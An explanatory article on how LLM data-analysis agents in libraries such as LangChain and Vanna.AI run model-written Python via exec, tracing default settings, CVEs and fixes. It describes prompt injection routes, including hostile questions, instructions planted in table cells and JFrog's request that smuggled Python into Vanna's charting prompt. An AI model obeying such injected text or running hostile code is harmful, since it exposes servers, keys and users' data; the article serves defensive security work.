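# Unsafe Default Settings for Code Execution in LLM Agent Libraries

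## How a data-analysis agent comes to run Python

A data-analysis agent is a program that answers plain-language questions about a table, typically a CSV file or a spreadsheet. A language model turns the question into a few lines of Python, an interpreter runs them, and the model uses the result to write an answer. Open-source libraries have made such agents easy to build. Some of these libraries can run the model's Python inside the developer's own application, depending on a parameter that may be on by default, undocumented, or set by an intermediate product. From 2023 to 2026, this arrangement led to a series of vulnerabilities, some of which let outsiders run arbitrary code on other people's servers.

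*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a large language model as a neural network that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text by predicting which characters or words are likely to come next. Program code is also text, so a model can write it. But the model cannot run code, open a file or count rows on its own, so the program around it has to do that.

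That program becomes an agent when the model's replies determine what it does next. LangChain, a widely used open-source library for building applications on language models, calls a program a "chain" if the developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, and an "agent" if the model determines which actions to take and in which order. The agent gives the model a list of tools, which are ordinary functions, each with a name and a short description. The model replies with the name of a tool and an input for it, and the agent makes the call.

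The most important tool here is the Python REPL tool, which receives a string of Python, runs it and returns the result. It is named after the read–eval–print loop, the interactive prompt where programmers try out code line by line. LangChain describes its version to the model as "A Python shell. Use this to execute python commands." Generated code is Python that a model writes in answer to a request and that the agent passes to an interpreter.

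### One question about titanic.csv

LangChain's *CSV Agent*, a notebook from the library's older documentation, records a session with `titanic.csv`, a list of the ship's passengers with one row per person. A user asks how many rows there are. The model outputs a statement that the rows need to be counted, the name of the Python tool, and the input `len(df)`, where `df` is the table in memory and `len` is Python's function for length. The tool runs this code and returns 891. The agent adds the number to the prompt and calls the model again, and the model outputs an answer for the user, that there are 891 rows.

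The agent runs Python because the model has not read the table, or has read only its first few rows, so a count or an average over 891 passengers has to be computed. With a general interpreter, the developer also does not have to anticipate every question. When the same user asks how many people had more than three siblings aboard, the model writes a filter on the relevant column and gets 30, even though nobody had written a function to count siblings. LangChain's *Python REPL integration* recommends this method for complex calculations, where generated code can do better than a direct answer from the model.

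### The same question in the source code

The user's program calls `create_csv_agent` with a model and a file name. This function does little more than load the file into a data frame, the in-memory table of Python's pandas library, and pass it to a second function, `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`. *GPT LangChain experimental agent*, a developer's question on a programming forum, includes an error trace that shows the hand-over: the first function simply returns whatever the second one builds, and forwards any extra arguments unchanged. (The error arose because the developer had not set `allow_dangerous_code`, an opt-in that LangChain now requires.)

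LangChain's `create_pandas_dataframe_agent` stores the table in a dictionary under the name `df` and passes that dictionary to a new `PythonAstREPLTool`, the agent's Python REPL tool. The function then assembles the prompt and returns an `AgentExecutor`, which runs the agent in a loop. It sends the prompt to the model, extracts the tool name and input from the reply, calls the tool, appends the result and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches its limit, 15 rounds by default. No step in the function requires a person to approve the code. The notebook's `verbose=True` option prints each step, but the loop does not pause for review.

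`PythonAstREPLTool` receives the string `len(df)` and first calls `sanitize_input`, which strips the whitespace, backticks and leading word "python" that models usually add when they format code for display. Despite its name, the function does not check whether the code is safe. The tool then parses the string into Python statements and separates the last one from the rest.

The tool runs code with two built-in Python functions. `exec` runs a series of statements and returns nothing, while `eval` evaluates a single expression and returns its value. The tool passes every statement except the last to `exec` and tries the last one with `eval`, so that the agent gets a value back. `len(df)` is the only statement in its code, so it goes straight to `eval`, which returns 891. If `eval` fails, as it does on an `import` line because that isn't an expression, the tool runs the statement with `exec`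 instead. If that also fails, the tool returns the error message to the model as text.

Python's official *Built-in functions* page gives the same warning for both `eval` and `exec`: "Calling it with untrusted user-supplied input will lead to security vulnerabilities." The safety of these agents depends, in effect, on whether a string from a language model counts as untrusted input. The tool's code treats any valid Python the same way it treats `len(df)`.

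### What the running code inherits

`exec` and `eval` run generated code inside the application's own process instead of starting a new program. A process is the operating system's unit for a running program, with its own memory and the permissions of a user account. The operating system applies the same permissions to the developer's code and the model's because it cannot tell them apart. *Dynamic code*, from the documentation of OpenMV, a maker of programmable cameras, warns that input passed to these functions can do anything the calling script could do, including deleting every file on the device.

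The dictionary that the LangChain tool passes along contains only the table, but Python automatically adds its built-in functions to the namespace, including the ones that open files and import modules. Restricting these functions does not help much, since Python's maintainers state that overriding the built-ins "is not a security mechanism". In a harmless example from the Titanic session, the model was asked for the square root of the average age and wrote a line that used Python's `math` module, which caused an error because the module had not been imported. The model then wrote `import math`, and the next attempt worked. Python's modules for handling files, starting other programs and opening network connections can be imported in the same way.

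What the generated code can reach depends on the application. It can read, change or delete any file that the application's account can. It can also read environment variables, which are named values passed to a program when it starts, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. The forum developer's application reads its OpenAI key from an environment variable. In a guide to CSV agents by Cohere, a company that develops language models, the script that builds the agent also sets the Cohere key. Generated code can read both keys. It can also use the network, which on a company server may include databases and internal services that outsiders cannot contact directly. If a web application serves many visitors from one process, it also holds their data in the same memory as the generated code.

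The row count needed access to only one table, but the code received the authority of the whole application. This is not a defect in `exec`, since a program that runs Python for its owner needs some authority to be useful. The usual way to limit the code's authority is isolation, which means running the code behind a boundary enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine.

### Two ways to reach the interpreter

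To use that authority, an attacker has to get the model to write the code they want. They do this with prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. It works because a model receives everything as one stream of text. Alt and colleagues explain that the model cannot distinguish the manufacturer's instructions from the user's input, so a later sentence may override an earlier rule.

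An attacker can make the agent run harmful code directly, by typing a request that has nothing to do with data analysis. The model translates the request into Python, and the tool runs it. Alt and colleagues give the example of a web application that solves mathematical problems by having a model write code. An attacker who writes no Python can still word the "problem" so that the generated code encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

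Whether this is an attack depends on who is using the agent. Someone with the agent on their own laptop can already run any Python there, so they gain nothing by going through a model. If the same agent is behind a web page, visitors gain the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network, which security researchers call remote code execution (RCE). Putting an agent behind a web page takes little code. Streamlit makes software that turns Python scripts into web applications, and its *LangChain tutorial #5* builds an "Ask the Data" page in 47 lines, with a file to load, a box for the question, and LangChain's pandas agent behind them.

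When researchers find such a hole in a published product, it usually receives a public identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list and a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OSV's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), a record in an open vulnerability database, concerns the CSV agent in Langflow, a tool for building agents. Its score is 9.8, which is rated critical. The score reflects judgements that an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by another user, and that the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. CVSS rates how bad an attack would be, but does not estimate how many installations are exposed or how likely anyone is to attack them.

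In an indirect attack, the attacker puts a hostile instruction in a table cell, and an honest user then asks the agent a question about the table. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), such an attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, only the ability to place content somewhere the agent will read it, such as a document or a database record. Many tables contain text from strangers, such as customer names, support tickets, survey answers and product reviews. A company may export this data to CSV and analyse it without anyone reading the free-text columns.

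In LangChain's pandas agent, text from the table reaches the model before any code runs. The parameter `include_df_in_prompt` is `True` by default and `number_of_head_rows` is 5, so LangChain pastes the first five rows into the prompt as a text table. If there are several tables, it includes the first five rows of each. This is reasonable, because a model that has seen the column names and some typical values writes better code. In its prompt for a similar agent, Cohere tells the model to use the rows as a sample of the table's structure and not to calculate from them. But the rows are text in the same prompt, so an instruction in a passenger's name would appear a few lines from the developer's instructions.

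Setting `include_df_in_prompt` to `False` removes the rows from the opening prompt, but text from the file can still reach the model because the agent feeds every tool result back to it. If the generated code prints rows to learn the column names or to answer a question about the comments, the text of those rows enters the prompt, wherever they are in the file. In many web applications, including the forum developer's, the same visitor uploads the file and types the question, and so controls both routes into the prompt.

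The survey cites two benchmarks in which indirect injection succeeded in more than 60 per cent of attempts against leading models, though those tests involved agents with many kinds of tools, and models have changed since. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested five attack scenarios on seven models and found that susceptibility varied substantially. The study targeted an application that could be tricked into sending web requests and did not cover the execution of generated code, so its results apply here only by analogy. The structure it describes does apply. The weakness usually lies in whatever trusts the model's output, while the model acts as a "confused deputy", a component with legitimate authority that carries out the instructions of someone who has none. A more resistant model makes the attack fail more often but does not remove the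 `exec` call.

Hidden instructions now also appear outside laboratories. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 cases on 11,700 pages, or about one address in 100,000. Around 70 per cent were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for CSV files. A table compiled from web text could include such instructions even if nobody had targeted the agent.

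### Code that is wrong without being hostile

Generated code can also do damage when nobody is attacking. LangChain's notice on the pandas agent lists data loss alongside data breaches, and a simple mistake can cause data loss. Suppose a user asks for the average age of the Titanic's passengers, and the model writes code that first deletes every row without an age. The average is correct, but `df` is the application's own table, not a copy. Because 177 passengers have no recorded age, the next person to ask for the number of rows would get 714. If the code had also saved the table back to `titanic.csv`, the rows would be gone from the file too.

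Most mistakes are harmless, like the missing `math` module, and the loop handles them by showing the model its error and letting it try again. But when the last expression fails partway through, the tool runs it a second time with `exec`, so a call that adds records to a file and then hits an error may add them twice. The tool also sets no time limit on the code it runs, so if the model accidentally writes an endless loop, the loop will occupy the application until someone stops it.

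Accidents and hostile code require different defences. Working on a copy of the data or keeping backups protects against most accidents, but neither prevents hostile code from reading an access key and sending it elsewhere.

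## The settings that permit code execution, and their defaults

An access key is safe from generated code only if the code never runs, or runs somewhere without the key. Agent libraries give developers some control over this through execution settings, which are parameters, environment variables or other options that control whether or where generated code runs. Their names do not reliably indicate what they do. In LangChain, setting `allow_dangerous_code` to `True` lets generated code run in the same interpreter and the same process as before the parameter was added. In Vanna.AI, a library for querying databases in plain language, `visualize` controlled whether model-generated Python ran on the server.

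### Building the agent as permission

In the simplest arrangement, there is no execution setting, and building the agent also allows it to run code. An earlier version of LangChain's pandas agent worked this way. Its constructor had parameters for the prompt, the number of sample rows and the time limit, but none for permission to run Python. The docstring had no security notice either. It mentioned `PythonAstREPLTool` twice, as the tool to which any extra tools would be added and in the description of the return value, but readers had to know what that name meant to see that the agent could run code.

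That version also accepted arguments it did not recognise, warning only that it no longer supported them. Suppose a developer writes `allow_dangerous_code=False`, expecting the agent to refuse, and the program runs on a machine with the older version. The function prints a warning and returns a working agent with a Python interpreter. Security engineers call this failing open, because the program continues without the protection instead of refusing to run (failing closed).

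### Acknowledgement flags

LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` is an acknowledgement flag, a setting that the developer must switch on to accept a risk but that does not change how the code runs. Yurtsev added it in *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* to make the agents' reliance on a Python tool obvious.

The default is `False`, which makes the current function stop with an error before it loads pandas or builds any tool. With `True`, the function builds `PythonAstREPLTool` around the table, as it always has. The parameter has no other effect. According to LangChain's *create_pandas_dataframe_agent*, the agent "requires a specially sandboxed environment to be safely used", a sandbox being an isolated place to run code. But the function neither creates a sandbox nor checks for one, so it accepts `True` whether or not the developer has set one up.

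The flag fails closed, so users must set `allow_dangerous_code=True` to build the current agent, though they may do so without much thought. The example in the function's description omits the flag, as do the examples in LangChain's *Pandas Dataframe integration*, which also carries a notice that the `langchain-experimental` package is no longer maintained. Anyone who copies these examples into a current installation gets an error message that includes the exact setting needed to resolve it.

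### Switches and choices of location

CrewAI, a library for building teams of agents, has a setting called `allow_code_execution` that adds a code tool to an agent. When it is off, the agent still works, and the model can write Python in its reply, but the agent has no tool to run it. This makes the setting more useful than an acknowledgement flag like the one in LangChain's pandas agent, which cannot be created unless the flag is set.

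Other settings determine where the code runs. In AutoGen, Microsoft's library for conversations between agents, the `use_docker` parameter determines whether code runs in a Docker container or directly on the machine. Docker is software that runs programs in containers, which have their own file system and, depending on the configuration, limited network access. In smolagents, a small agent library from Hugging Face, the developer chooses the type of executor, the component that runs the code. The executor type can have more than two values, so it can specify the application's own process, a local container or a remote service.

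PandasAI, a library for asking questions about data frames, also treats where code runs as a separate matter. Its *Privacy & Security* states that the library runs Python written by language models, and recommends a sandbox for applications whose users might manipulate the model. PandasAI describes the sandbox as a Docker container that works entirely offline. Working offline is important for data analysis because the code has to be able to read the table. A container with an open network connection would protect the application's files but would still let hostile code send the table to an outsider.

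### Lists of permitted imports

Some libraries restrict what generated code may load. LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to data, has a `PandasQueryEngine` that turns a question into pandas code and evaluates it. *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), by the security company HiddenLayer, shows that the functions that evaluate the code compare imports with a constant in the source code, `ALLOWED_IMPORTS`, whose entries include `math`, `datetime`, `pandas` and `numpy`. Vizro-AI, which generates charts and dashboards, publishes a list of nine permitted packages, along with the built-in functions that generated code may call and the methods it may not call.

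An import list limits what code can import, but doesn't control whether or where the code runs. In LlamaIndex, code that passes the import check still runs in a Python interpreter inside the application. Neither Vizro-AI nor LlamaIndex presents its list as sufficient. Vizro-AI recommends an isolated environment because such safeguards "can never be 100% effective", and LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine* mentions some filtering but advises against production use without heavy sandboxing or virtual machines.

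LlamaIndex also used packaging as a warning. Its documentation for version 0.9.48 stated that the engine could execute arbitrary code on the machine running it. A maintainer later announced on the LlamaIndex forum that the engine would move to `llama-index-experimental` for that reason. Developers now have to install that package separately, which is a weak form of opt-in because "experimental" usually suggests that software may break or change, not that strangers may be able to run programs through it.

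### Vanna.AI and the charting option

Vanna.AI turns questions into SQL database queries, and developers can use it in a notebook, a web page or a Slack bot. The software company JFrog examined the library because a model connected to a database looked like an obvious target. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) reports a more serious problem in the part of Vanna that draws charts.

A developer passes a question to a function called `ask`, for example "What are the top 10 customers by sales?" The model writes an SQL query, and Vanna runs it and stores the result in a data frame. If `visualize` is `True`, Vanna calls the model again to request Python code for a Plotly chart. The prompt for this call contains the original question, the SQL query, and the result's column names and types. Vanna extracts the Python from the reply and passes it to `exec`, together with the data frame and two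 Plotly modules. It then looks for the chart in a variable called `fig`.

One question therefore produces two pieces of generated code, one in SQL and one in Python. Any developer would expect the SQL, since generating it is the product's purpose. The Python is generated only to draw a picture, but it can do far more than the SQL because it runs inside the application's process. A read-only database account is a sensible precaution against bad SQL, but it does not restrict the Python.

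An attacker's text can enter the charting prompt through the question or through the query that the model wrote from it, but the query must first be valid SQL. When JFrog's researchers told the model to ignore its instructions and laugh, it answered "Haha!", which the database rejected as a syntax error, and Vanna produced no chart. The researchers then found a request that led to a valid query and still carried an instruction into the charting prompt. The model added their Python to its charting code, and `exec` ran it. Their demonstration only listed the files in the current directory, but other Python would have run in the same way.

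The researchers made the attack directly, by typing it as a question. Vanna's charting prompt includes no rows from the result, so malicious text in a table cell does not enter that prompt, though it would enter the opening prompt of LangChain's pandas agent.

#### The default and its documentation

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the flaw on 31 May 2024. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail* (2024), an attack is possible when `ask` receives outside input with `visualize` set to `True`, which is the "default behavior". JFrog describes the same behavior in its walkthrough of the source code. A developer who passed visitors' questions to `ask` without changing any options therefore gave those visitors a way to reach `exec`.

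Vanna's documentation made this hard to notice. Its API reference describes `ask` as a convenience wrapper around five other functions, including one that generates Plotly code and one that turns it into a figure. The entry for `ask` explains four arguments but not `visualize`, which is also missing from the signature in Vanna's reference for the underlying class. Both pages are undated, and neither mentions a security risk. They may describe releases from before `visualize` existed. If so, callers had even less control in those releases, because `ask` returned a chart and its signature had no argument for declining it.

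Vanna's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests setting `visualize=False` if `ask` takes too long because Plotly cannot draw the data. This also prevents `ask` from reaching `exec`, though a developer who followed the advice to save time would have no reason to know that.

Another page describes `ask` as a convenience for Jupyter notebooks, which people usually run on their own machines. Outside a notebook, Vanna recommends calling the separate functions because `ask` returns nothing until all of them have finished; it does not cite security as a reason. Following this advice does not necessarily prevent generated code from running. Vanna's built-in web application calls the functions separately, and its sequence includes generating the Plotly code and running it. The `visualize` option belongs to `ask`, so it does not apply to that sequence.

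#### Two reports of one flaw

Tong Liu found the same problem independently and reported it through Huntr, a platform that pays for vulnerability reports. The problem received a second identifier, CVE-2024-5826, in June 2024. The first record names the option and its default, while NVD's *CVE-2024-5826 Detail* (2024) gives the root cause as "the lack of a sandbox when executing LLM-generated code".

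Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different fixes. Changing the default to `False` would protect developers who never wanted charts. Developers who do want charts, as many people who analyse data do, would still be left with the same `exec` call. A sandbox would protect both groups but require more work from the maintainer or the developer.

The severity of the first report depends on the version of CVSS used. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-561* (2026) lists 8.1 (high) under CVSS 3.1 and 9.2 (critical) under CVSS 4.0. Both scores are for an attack over the network by someone without an account. CVSS 3.1 rates the attack's complexity as high, which is the only difference from the ratings behind Langflow's 9.8. CVSS 4.0 rates the complexity as low and separately rates whether the target must be in a particular condition.

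#### What changed

JFrog reports that Vanna's maintainer responded by adding a guide for developers. Vanna's *Hardening Guide* says the default settings are for getting a personal assistant or proof of concept running quickly. It warns that `generate_plotly_code` can produce any Python code, and that developers who expose it to end users should use a sandbox. It also says the starter web pages have no login.

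The guide also describes an alternative that needs no sandbox, in which developers override `generate_plotly_code` to return an empty string and Vanna chooses a chart by fixed rules. The library could therefore already draw charts without generated Python, but by default it used the model's code, which allowed more flexibility. In the guide's outline of the web application, Vanna calls a function before running the SQL to decide whether the query should run, and developers can replace this function with their own. The outline includes no such check before running the Python.

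The guide informed developers of the risk but did not fix the code. OSV lists 0.5.5 as the last affected version but lists no fixed version, so 0.5.5 was probably the newest release at the time of the report. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5826* lists no vendor fix or workaround for the second identifier.

The larger change came with version 2.0, a complete rewrite. Vanna's *Migration Guide* describes replacing direct calls to `ask` with an agent that has separate tools, each of which the developer can restrict to certain groups of users. According to Vanna's *Built-in Tools*, the model gives the charting tool a file name, a chart type, column names and a title, and writes no Python. Running Python requires another tool, `RunPythonFileTool`, which the developer has to register. The page describes this tool as sandboxed, but that is weak evidence because the page carries a notice that its text is a placeholder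 written by a language model and may be inaccurate.

The rewrite did not remove the old code from the package. In March 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-4511* (2026), a record about an `exec` call in Vanna's `legacy` folder. According to the record, versions up to 2.0.2 are affected and the vendor did not respond to the report. Eight days later, the owner archived Vanna's public repository, which made it read-only. Version 2.0.2 was still the current release on the Python Package Index in December 2026, so a fix seems unlikely. A migrated application does not necessarily use the old code for charts. Vanna provides an adapter for developers who cannot rewrite their applications immediately, and the tools it lists for the adapter run SQL and search saved examples.

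### The settings compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Unknown" means not confirmed from primary documentation.

| Library | Setting | Default when introduced | Default now | Where code runs by default | Does the documentation state the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, pandas agent | `allow_dangerous_code` | `False` | `False`; package no longer maintained | Nowhere until the developer opts in, then in the application's process | Yes |
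| LlamaIndex, pandas query engine | Fixed list of permitted imports | In force by version 0.10.29 | Some filtering; current list unknown | In the application's process | Yes |
| PandasAI, version 3 | Docker sandbox | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Vanna, `ask` | `visualize` | Unknown; `True` by May 2024 | Unknown in the legacy code | In the application's process | Not in the reference for `ask`; yes in the later hardening guide |
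| Vanna, version 2.0 agents | Registering `RunPythonFileTool` | Not registered | Not registered | Nowhere until registered, then in a sandbox according to placeholder documentation | Advises caution and restriction to administrators |
| CrewAI | `allow_code_execution` | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AutoGen | `use_docker` | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
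| smolagents | Executor type | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The default and location columns can vary independently. LangChain's agent is off by default, but once it is on, the code has the full authority of the application. Vanna's `ask` ran code in the same place but was on by default. LangChain's default ensures that the developer agrees to code execution, but it does not limit what the code can do afterward.

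An application can refuse to run generated code, run it in isolation, or run it in its own process. A boolean has only two values, so it cannot express all three options. When `allow_dangerous_code` or `visualize` is `True`, code runs without isolation, but neither name indicates this. `False` looks like the cautious choice for `use_docker` because the option sounds technical, but it turns off the container and the code still runs.

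## How LangChain moved from a hidden Python tool to a required opt-in

LangChain added `allow_dangerous_code` in June 2024, fourteen months after the first public record of such a vulnerability in the library. In the meantime, its maintainers removed the Python interpreter from one component and moved the other components to a separate package without changing how they worked.

### The maths chain

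The first record concerned `LLMMathChain`, which used a model to turn an arithmetic question into Python, then ran the Python to get a number. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), published on 5 April 2023, states that prompt injection could make the chain run arbitrary code through `exec` in every version up to 0.0.131. Its severity score is 9.8, the same as for Langflow's CSV agent.

Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, later traced how LangChain's developers tried to fix the problem. It had been experimenting with LangChain's pandas agent to answer questions about its product ratings, and had asked the security firm Include Security to review the design. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes an early proposal that relied on `eval`. The proposal stopped some of the attacks in the original bug report, but an attacker could still run operating-system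 commands, and other developers objected that the fix was incomplete.

LangChain's *Commit Graph* (2023) shows that on 16 April 2023 another contributor replaced the chain's Python REPL with numexpr, a library that evaluates a much smaller language of numerical expressions. The chain scored the same on a small set of maths problems after the change. The contributor wrote that a calculator should accept only mathematical expressions, and that more permissive tools would need other protection, perhaps a combination of input checks, a restricted form of Python and a Docker container with few privileges.

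The change came between versions 0.0.141 and 0.0.142, but the vulnerability databases do not reflect this. GCVE's *PYSEC-2023-18* (2023), a copy of the advisory for the Python Package Index, gives 0.0.132 as the fixed version, so a developer who relied on it could have stopped upgrading while the chain still ran Python. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists no solution, even though GitLab updated the entry in February 2025, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no reason to upgrade.

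Numexpr then turned out to have the same weakness. According to *CVE-2023-39631*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database, the library's `evaluate` function used Python's `eval` internally and did not properly clean its input, so text that reached the function could again run arbitrary Python. The discovery dates from July 2023, three months after the switch. The plan to allow only arithmetic was reasonable, but it relied on numexpr to enforce that limit. LangChain made numexpr an optional dependency in version 0.0.308, according to GCVE's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023), which helped applications that did not need the maths chain.

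The data agents could not use the numerical evaluator because questions about a table require filters, groupings and joins, which it does not offer. Allowing only pandas operations would not have been safe, because pandas can read and write files. Developers discussed a restricted Python, a small container, and WebAssembly, a format for running programs inside a confined virtual machine. Consumer Reports found three of these discussions on GitHub, all unresolved and closed by a bot after they became inactive.

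### The same code in a new package

In July 2023, LangChain's maintainers began to split the library to clear the main package of CVEs. They released the first version of a separate package, `langchain_experimental`, on 22 July and gave users a week to migrate. The announcement promised "Zero changes to functionality" for the components that moved. These included `PALChain`, which answers questions by having a model write a program, and `SQLDatabaseChain`, which has the model write database queries instead.

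In *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*, published on 31 July, LangChain (2023) reported that it had moved every component with a CVE into a new package, langchain_experimental. It warned that a model could produce code that deletes all files, either by mistake or because of prompt injection. LangChain wanted to make the main package more suitable for production and to accept experimental features faster in the new one.

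The pandas and CSV agents remained in the main package, although users of both had asked whether they would move too. Two weeks after the post, these agents also had a CVE. *Arbitrary Code Execution* (2023), from Snyk, a company that sells security software, dates the disclosure of CVE-2023-39659 to 15 August. The record names the `PythonAstREPLTool` method that runs the code. Snyk's demonstration loads a table, creates a pandas agent and a Spark agent (Spark is a system for processing large tables), and puts Python code in an ordinary-looking question. It requires no flaw in Python or pandas because the tool is designed to run code.

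LangChain responded by moving these agents too. From version 0.0.314, *Add deprecation warnings* made the agents and REPL tools print a notice that they would leave the main package on 27 October 2023. On that day Yurtsev merged pull request 12427, *Deprecate PythonRepl tools and Pandas/Xorbits/Spark DataFrame/Python/CSV agents* (2023). LangChain explained in the commit message that it was deprecating the agents because they relied on a Python REPL, that the code was safe only with appropriate sandboxing, and that it remained available in `langchain_experimental`.

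After merging the pull request, Yurtsev added CVE-2023-39659 to its title. The vulnerability databases listed the move as a fix, with instructions to upgrade to 0.0.325 or later. That advice was correct for the main package, which no longer contained the agents. People who used `langchain` only to call a model benefited because the upgrade removed an interpreter they had never asked for. But anyone who needed the pandas agent had to get it from the other package, where the same model output still reached the same `exec` call.

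Include Security's consultant discovered this by reading the source code as well as the database entry. The review covered LangChain 0.1.16, and Consumer Reports writes that Snyk's demonstration still worked on the latest version of the code. Snyk's entry now has a note that users of the experimental package might still be affected, but its main instruction is still to upgrade `langchain`. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began experimenting with alternatives.

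### What the flag does

Pull request 22860 introduced the new package's first required opt-in. LangChain's *Commit Graph* (2024) dates it to 13 June 2024. Yurtsev marked the change "major", although the version number in LangChain's package file rose only from 0.0.60 to 0.0.61 on 14 June. Existing programs that built a pandas agent stopped working after the upgrade.

The parameter appears in the signature of `create_pandas_dataframe_agent` as `allow_dangerous_code: bool = False`, and the function uses it in one place:

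```python
if not allow_dangerous_code:
    raise ValueError(...)
```

If the developer passes `True`, the function does not raise the error and runs the same code as before the check was added. It does not pass the value to `PythonAstREPLTool`, so the tool cannot check whether the developer opted in, and it runs code as it did in 0.0.60.

The condition accepts any value that Python counts as true, not just `True`. Environment variables contain text, and Python counts any non-empty text as true, including "False". If a developer reads the setting from an environment variable without converting the text to a Boolean, an operator who writes "False" in a configuration file would still get a working interpreter.

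The pull request added the same check to the Spark agent and to the agent for Xorbits, a library for large tables. The CSV agent needed no check of its own because it forwards its arguments to the pandas agent. The pull request also added the flag to `PALChain`, which already had checks on generated code that researchers had bypassed (CVE-2023-36258, CVE-2023-44467 and CVE-2024-27444). The new tests for the pandas agent confirm that `False` raises an error and `True` does not. They do not test where the code runs, since the pull request did not change that.

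LangChain did not add the flag to the REPL tools themselves. A developer can give `PythonAstREPLTool` directly to an agent without getting an error, and the same is true of `PythonREPL`, the simpler class behind another of LangChain's tools. LangChain's current documentation still shows how to turn `PythonREPL` into a tool for an agent. The example's output includes the logged warning "Python REPL can execute arbitrary code. Use with caution," but the warning does not stop the code from running.

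### What it achieves

The flag's main benefit is that it reached developers who already used the agents. A security notice in the documentation helps only those who open the page, but an exception stops every upgraded program that calls one of these functions. Developers who had used `create_csv_agent` for a year without knowing that it contained an interpreter learned this in June 2024 if they upgraded. An application pinned to version 0.0.60 would have kept running without raising the exception.

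The flag also makes these agents easier to find in code. Before 0.0.61, a reviewer had to know which LangChain functions contained an interpreter. Now a text search for `allow_dangerous_code` finds most of the places where a program builds one of these agents, and a team can require a second person to approve any change that adds the flag. The search works only in code the team can see, and a wrapper such as Langflow may set the value in its own source, where the user has no reason to look.

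The person who sets the flag decides once for every later request. This is reasonable in a notebook, where the developer who accepts the risk also types the questions. On a public web page, the developer accepts the risk before any visitor arrives, and the code cannot distinguish this situation from the notebook. A developer may also set the flag for a prototype on a laptop and later put the same program on a server without being asked to confirm the choice again.

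Providing a sandbox, the notice's main condition, is harder than setting the flag. `PythonAstREPLTool` runs in the same process as the rest of the agent, so a developer who wants the tool in a container must put the whole agent there, along with the table, the model provider's key and, if the model is remote, a network connection. The container can protect the rest of the server, but the generated code can still reach the key, the table and the connection. To separate the interpreter from the agent, the developer has to replace the tool, and setting `allow_dangerous_code` does not do that.

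### How developers responded to the errors

The error message from Yurtsev's check includes a warning that the agent can execute arbitrary code and needs a sandbox. It also refers to the security notice in the function's documentation and to general security guidelines, and includes an instruction to set `allow_dangerous_code=True`. The function can check only whether the argument is set, so a developer who builds a sandbox but leaves the argument out still gets the error.

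The weakness comes more from the setting than from the message's wording. `True` is the only way to continue, so any accurate explanation of how to continue has to include it. If the message left it out, developers would look it up and write the same line of code a minute later.

The developer in *GPT LangChain experimental agent* got this message while building a web page for visitors' CSV files, which is the kind of application the notice warns about. The developer had followed the link in the message and searched for similar reports without success. The developer quoted the whole warning but treated it as a malfunction, asking what might be wrong and how to fix it. The reply gave good advice, which was to do a security analysis, create a sandbox, then add the argument and run the agent inside the sandbox. The exchange does not show whether the developer did the analysis or created the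 sandbox.

Developers had responded in much the same way to the package move in 2023. When a program tried to import one of the agents from its old location, LangChain raised an error that gave the new one. The advice in *Create_python_agent has been moved to langchain experimental*, a thread on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI, is only to install the new package and change the import. Another developer copied the import that LangChain suggested for the pandas agent, found that the path was wrong, and filed a bug report about the path.

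One error message from that period did include a warning about the danger. A public application on Hugging Face, which hosts demonstrations of AI models, fails at startup because it imports `PythonAstREPLTool` from the main package. The error message contains a notice that the tool has access to a Python REPL, a recommendation to use a sandbox, and instructions for how to "keep using this code as is". Nobody had followed those instructions when the page recorded the error. The move worked as a protection here because the program no longer starts.

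These few cases overrepresent people who got stuck. Developers who read the notice and built a sandbox, or who added the argument within seconds, had little reason to post. The threads do show that people in the middle of other work saw the errors as something broken that needed repair.

### The missing opt-in as a vulnerability

On 16 June 2024, three days after Yurtsev's change, the US database published a record about the versions that lacked it. NVD's *CVE-2024-38459 Detail* (2024) says that `langchain_experimental` before 0.0.61 "provides Python REPL access without an opt-in step". The weakness category is CWE-276, incorrect default permissions (CWE is a public catalogue of software weakness types). INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024) gives a score of 7.8, rated high.

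Snyk had filed CVE-2023-39659, which concerns the same tool, under CWE-94 (code injection), which treats the problem as an attacker's text becoming running code. The 2024 record is about the default, so the two records differ on what counts as a fix. An application on version 0.0.60 matches the 2024 record. If its developer upgrades to 0.0.61 and sets the flag to `True`, the application no longer matches, although a hostile question would have the same effect as before.

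According to NVD, the issue comes from an incomplete fix for CVE-2024-27444, one of the `PALChain` bypasses. That fix changed the checks on `PALChain`'s generated code, but the data agents had no such checks.

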